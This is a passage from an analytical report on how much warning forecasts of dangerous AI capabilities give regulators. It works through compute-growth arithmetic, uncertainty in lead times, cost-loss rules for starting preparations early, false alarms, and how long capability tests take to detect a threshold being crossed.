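Less evidence supports the sixfold row than the two rows above it. Anthropic chose six as a safety margin, and no experiment had shown that anyone could forecast a new ability that far ahead. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

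Only the thousandfold row gives years of warning, and it applies only to forecasts that start from the frontier. OpenAI's forecast started from much smaller models. Measured from the frontier, its compute multiple was only about eight, which gives 15.5, 9.2 and 5.7 months of warning in the three columns.

A forecaster who started from the frontier would have to predict the effect of new methods as well as more compute. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A thousand times that is 5 × 10²⁹, more than double Vladimir Nesov's guess for the largest pretraining run of 2031. In the middle scenario the ability would arrive sooner, after 30.6 months, because compute would have grown about 61-fold and the efficiency of methods about 16-fold, together about a thousandfold. OpenAI's method worked because the small and large models shared the same methods,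 so its success is little evidence that a forecast would hold across a 16-fold change in efficiency.

### One forecast through every term

In this example, a hacking forecast made from a lab's newest model has a multiple of four. A regulator reads the forecast four months after the lab finishes that model, and has to be ready when the lab releases the first model with the forecast ability. The table calculates the remaining warning one term at a time.

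| Term | Months left |
|---|---|
| Compute grows fivefold a year | 10.3 |
| Efficiency also grows threefold a year | 6.1 |
| Researchers find a twofold post-training gain at the start | 3.1 |
| The regulator reads the forecast after four months | −0.9 |
| The lab releases the new model three months after training it | 2.1 |

The regulator has 2.1 months before the public can misuse the model. If the regulator's job also covers theft of the model or what the lab's staff do with it, the last line doesn't apply and the lead time is −0.9 months, meaning the ability existed for almost four weeks before the regulator read the forecast.

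A forecast can give even less warning if it starts from a downloadable model. GLM-5.3 trailed closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In the 15-fold scenario, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.3 in 6.5 months. A fourfold forecast made from GLM-5.3 would therefore describe an ability that the frontier had probably already reached before the researchers ran any experiments. This treats the gap in scores as a gap in effective compute, which is only roughly right, but the start delay would easily exceed any warning gained from a small error.

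### The multiple that each measure needs

A planner can also start from the time needed and work out how far ahead the forecast must reach. For a measure with response time R in months, the formula rearranges to

$$N = P\,(g a)^{(R + s - e)/12}$$

An arrival time of two years, with no delays and no post-training gain, requires a multiple of 25 at fivefold annual growth, 225 at 15-fold and 6,561 at 81-fold. The next table shows the multiples required for several response times that companies and governments have needed.

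| Measure | Response time (months) | N at 5× | N at 15× | N at 81× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full round of tests, Anthropic | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Drafting the EU code of practice | 9 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 27 |
| A state law, from bill to first duties | 12 | 5 | 15 | 81 |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | 20 | 15 | 91 | 1,500 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement | 63 | 4,700 | 1.5 million | 10 billion |

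Forecasts of abilities that no available model has shown have reached at most 4.3 times ahead in compute. That gives enough warning for a round of tests in every scenario, for the code of practice only if methods don't improve, and for a new law in no scenario. The delays usually increase the multiple needed. In the 15-fold scenario, a regulator that needs nine months to act, reads the forecast four months after it is made, and has three months between training and release needs a forecast that reaches 9.6 times ahead, or 19 times if someone finds a twofold post-training gain.

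Repeating a fourfold forecast with every new frontier model doesn't solve this. Each forecast covers about six months from a later date, so the planner gets a series of six-month warnings about different abilities but never two years' warning of any one ability. Snell and colleagues suggest that particularly high-stakes settings may require forecasts that reach as far as OpenAI's thousandfold one. In the 15-fold scenario, a forecast that long would cover ASL-3 but barely half the time the EU took.

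### How uncertain the lead time is

For the same regulator, each input now takes one of three values, with a 50% chance of the middle value and a 25% chance of each of the other two. Combining g and a into one growth rate for effective compute leaves five inputs and 243 combinations, few enough to calculate every one. The middle values are those of the worked case, which has a lead time of 2.1 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input while holding the others fixed.

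| Input | Unfavourable value | Lead time (months) | Favourable value | Lead time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True compute multiple N | 1.33 | −1.0 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Post-training gain P | 5 | −1.0 | 1 | 5.1 |
| Start delay s | 7 months | −0.9 | 2 months | 4.1 |
| End delay e | 1 month | 0.1 | 6 months | 5.1 |
| Growth in effective compute | 81× a year | 0.9 | 5× a year | 4.2 |

The range for N is a factor of three in either direction, the error that Snell and colleagues allowed in their tests when counting a forecast as a success. Growth could be fivefold a year if training compute slowed to the 2.5-fold pace of chip sales and efficiency only doubled. The probabilities are judgements, and readers who disagree can redo the calculation with their own.

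The compute multiple changes the result most, by almost eight months, and the growth rate changes it least. The order reverses for long forecasts. If the multiple is 1,000 and compute grows 15-fold annually, a threefold error in the multiple still shifts the date by only about five months either way, but changing annual growth from fivefold to 81-fold shifts it by nearly 33 months.

Across all the combinations, the median lead time is 2.1 months, the same as in the worked case. The 80% range runs from −3.0 to 9.3 months, and there is a 31% chance that the regulator has no warning. A regulator who saw only the median might plan a two-month programme without knowing about this risk. The median depends only on the middle of the distribution, so it would be the same if every bad case were a week late or a year late.

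The 31% chance of having no warning would fall the most, to 8%, if the regulator always got the forecast within two months. Ruling out any unexpected post-training gain would lower it to 13%. Knowing that N was exactly four would lower it only to 28%, and knowing the growth rate exactly would lower it only to 29%. A government can ask labs for early results, but it can't order them not to discover better ways of using their models.

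The choice of which event ends the warning matters at least as much. If the warning ends when the lab's staff can use the model, the chance of no warning rises to 63%. If it ends when a downloadable model catches up, 9.5 months after the first model finishes training, every combination leaves at least two and a half months of warning.

These figures leave out some uncertainty. Growth over the few months of a short forecast is harder to estimate than the long-run average. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the period from February 2022 alone, the estimate was 4.4, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a fourfold multiple lasts 6.3 to 6.9 months on the long-run interval and 4.7 to 11.1 months on the recent one. Efficiency growth is also uncertain. The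 *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that studies can't rule out any rate from twofold to sixfold a year.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent, which they probably aren't. A burst of research would tend to raise the growth rate and produce post-training gains at the same time, which makes the worst combinations more likely than the calculation assumes. Estimates from the same source can also share errors, and Costa found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit came from a single METR programme. For both reasons, 31% is more likely to be too low than too high, given these ranges.

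### When to start preparing

Weather forecasters have a standard way of deciding when to act on an uncertain warning, which *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains. Someone can pay to protect against a storm or risk a larger loss. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, they should pay whenever the chance of the storm is above 10%, even if the storm probably won't come.

Preparing for an AI ability differs in one respect. If the ability appears, the planner will have to pay for the measure anyway, so money spent early is wasted only if the ability never comes. Let q be the chance that the ability appears and calls for the measure, K the cost of the measure, and H the harm from being late. A planner who is deciding whether to start now or wait for a forecast should start now if

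$$q \times \Pr(W < R) \times H > (1 - q) \times K$$

The left side is the chance that waiting would make the measure late, multiplied by the harm from being late. The right side is the expected cost of starting early. If the measure also costs money to run or slows useful work while it is in place, the right side should include those losses too. The rule assumes that a planner who starts now will finish in time. If starting now would still be too late to prevent some of the harm, H should exclude that harm.

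The regulator's 243 combinations give the chance that a measure would be late if it started only when the forecast arrived.

| Response time (months) | Chance of being late |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 6 | 78% |
| 9 | 89% |
| 12 | 95% |

The regulator could take a cheap, reversible measure: preparing a set of hacking tests and training staff to run them. This takes a month and costs $1 million, while being late would cost $50 million. If there is a 50% chance that the ability appears, waiting would cost an expected 0.5 × 0.37 × $50 million, or $9.25 million. Starting early would cost an expected $0.5 million, so the regulator should start.

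Most decisions to start early would look unnecessary afterwards. Out of 100 such decisions, the ability would never appear in 50. In another 31 it would appear, but the regulator would have been ready even if it had waited. Starting early would make the difference in only 19. It would still be the right policy, even if the chance that the ability appears were only 6%, or if the chance of being late were 5% rather than 37%.

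Now suppose the regulator is considering making every hospital replace its vulnerable equipment, which would be hard to undo. This would take nine months and cost $600 million, and being late would cost $500 million. With the same even chance that the ability appears, waiting has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.89 × $500 million, or about $223 million. Starting early has an expected cost of $300 million, so the regulator should wait.

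The regulator should wait on the costly measure, even though it is far more likely to be late than the cheap one, because there is a 50% chance that the ability never appears and the $600 million is wasted. It should start once it thinks the chance that the ability will appear is above about 57%. A better estimate of the date would hardly help, since the measure would almost certainly be late on any plausible date.

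The regulator can start with part of the measure. Suppose that $20 million would pay for drafting the order, listing the equipment and signing contracts with suppliers, and that this would cut the time needed to finish the measure from nine months to three. The chance of being late would fall from 89% to 58%, reducing expected harm by more than $75 million. Since the expected waste is only $10 million, the regulator should do this part at once and hold back the rest.

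*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar distinction without the arithmetic. When a danger begins as soon as a model exists, it recommends planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared is much worse than building the means to test for the danger sooner than necessary. For jobs and education, it would tie policies to effects that governments can already observe, such as changes in wages. That is sensible if the disruption takes years, but if it came within months, waiting for wage data before acting would create the same problem as waiting for a forecast before passing a law.

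### False alarms and waiting for proof

The rule above includes the money a false alarm wastes, but not its effect on how people respond to the next warning. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adjusts the weather rule for people who stop responding after too many false alarms. A forecaster can then do more good by warning only when the probability is higher than the costs alone would require.

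In a hypothetical example, a regulator that warns hospitals at the slightest sign might catch nine of ten real threats, but raise so many false alarms that only 40% of hospitals act on each warning. That protects hospitals as much as if they had all acted on 3.6 threats. A stricter regulator might catch only six of the ten, but if 80% of hospitals act each time, the equivalent figure is 4.8. This is a reason to issue public warnings sparingly, but a much weaker reason to delay work that the regulator's staff can do on their own.

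Verkade (2011) found that warning people of floods earlier does not necessarily reduce the risk further. The best lead time depends on how uncertain the forecast is and on how the cost of protection compares with the loss. Similarly, an AI forecast that looks further ahead gives people more time to prepare but also makes them more likely to prepare for the wrong thing.

Because these costs differ between users, forecasters should publish probabilities instead of a single date. Palmer and Richardson tested this on forecasts of heavy rain in Europe in the summer of 2014. For users whose protection was very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss, a single best forecast was no more useful than knowing how often heavy rain falls. Probabilities from many parallel forecasts helped a much wider range of users. Weather services can check their probabilities against the weather every day, but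 AI forecasters have no comparable record for new abilities. A planner should therefore try several probabilities and see whether the decision changes. For the hacking tests, the decision stayed the same.

Another way to avoid false alarms is to wait until tests show that a model has the ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how long that can take. Testers judge a model by the most dangerous thing that any test has caught it doing, so in the model their estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is

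$$\Pr(\text{noticed}) = 1 - e^{-kx}$$

where x is how far past the threshold the model is and k is the sensitivity of the tests. For a model exactly at the threshold, the chance is zero.

Suppose that danger rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and that the tests have a 50% chance of catching a model with twice the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. They then have a 90% chance of catching a model with ten times as much. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, frontier models reach those two levels 3.1 and 10.2 months after crossing the threshold. A planner who waits for a positive test loses these months as well as all the time before the crossing. Bova and colleagues recommend that testers build some tests for more severe dangers as well as tests near the level they think models have reached. This limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed.
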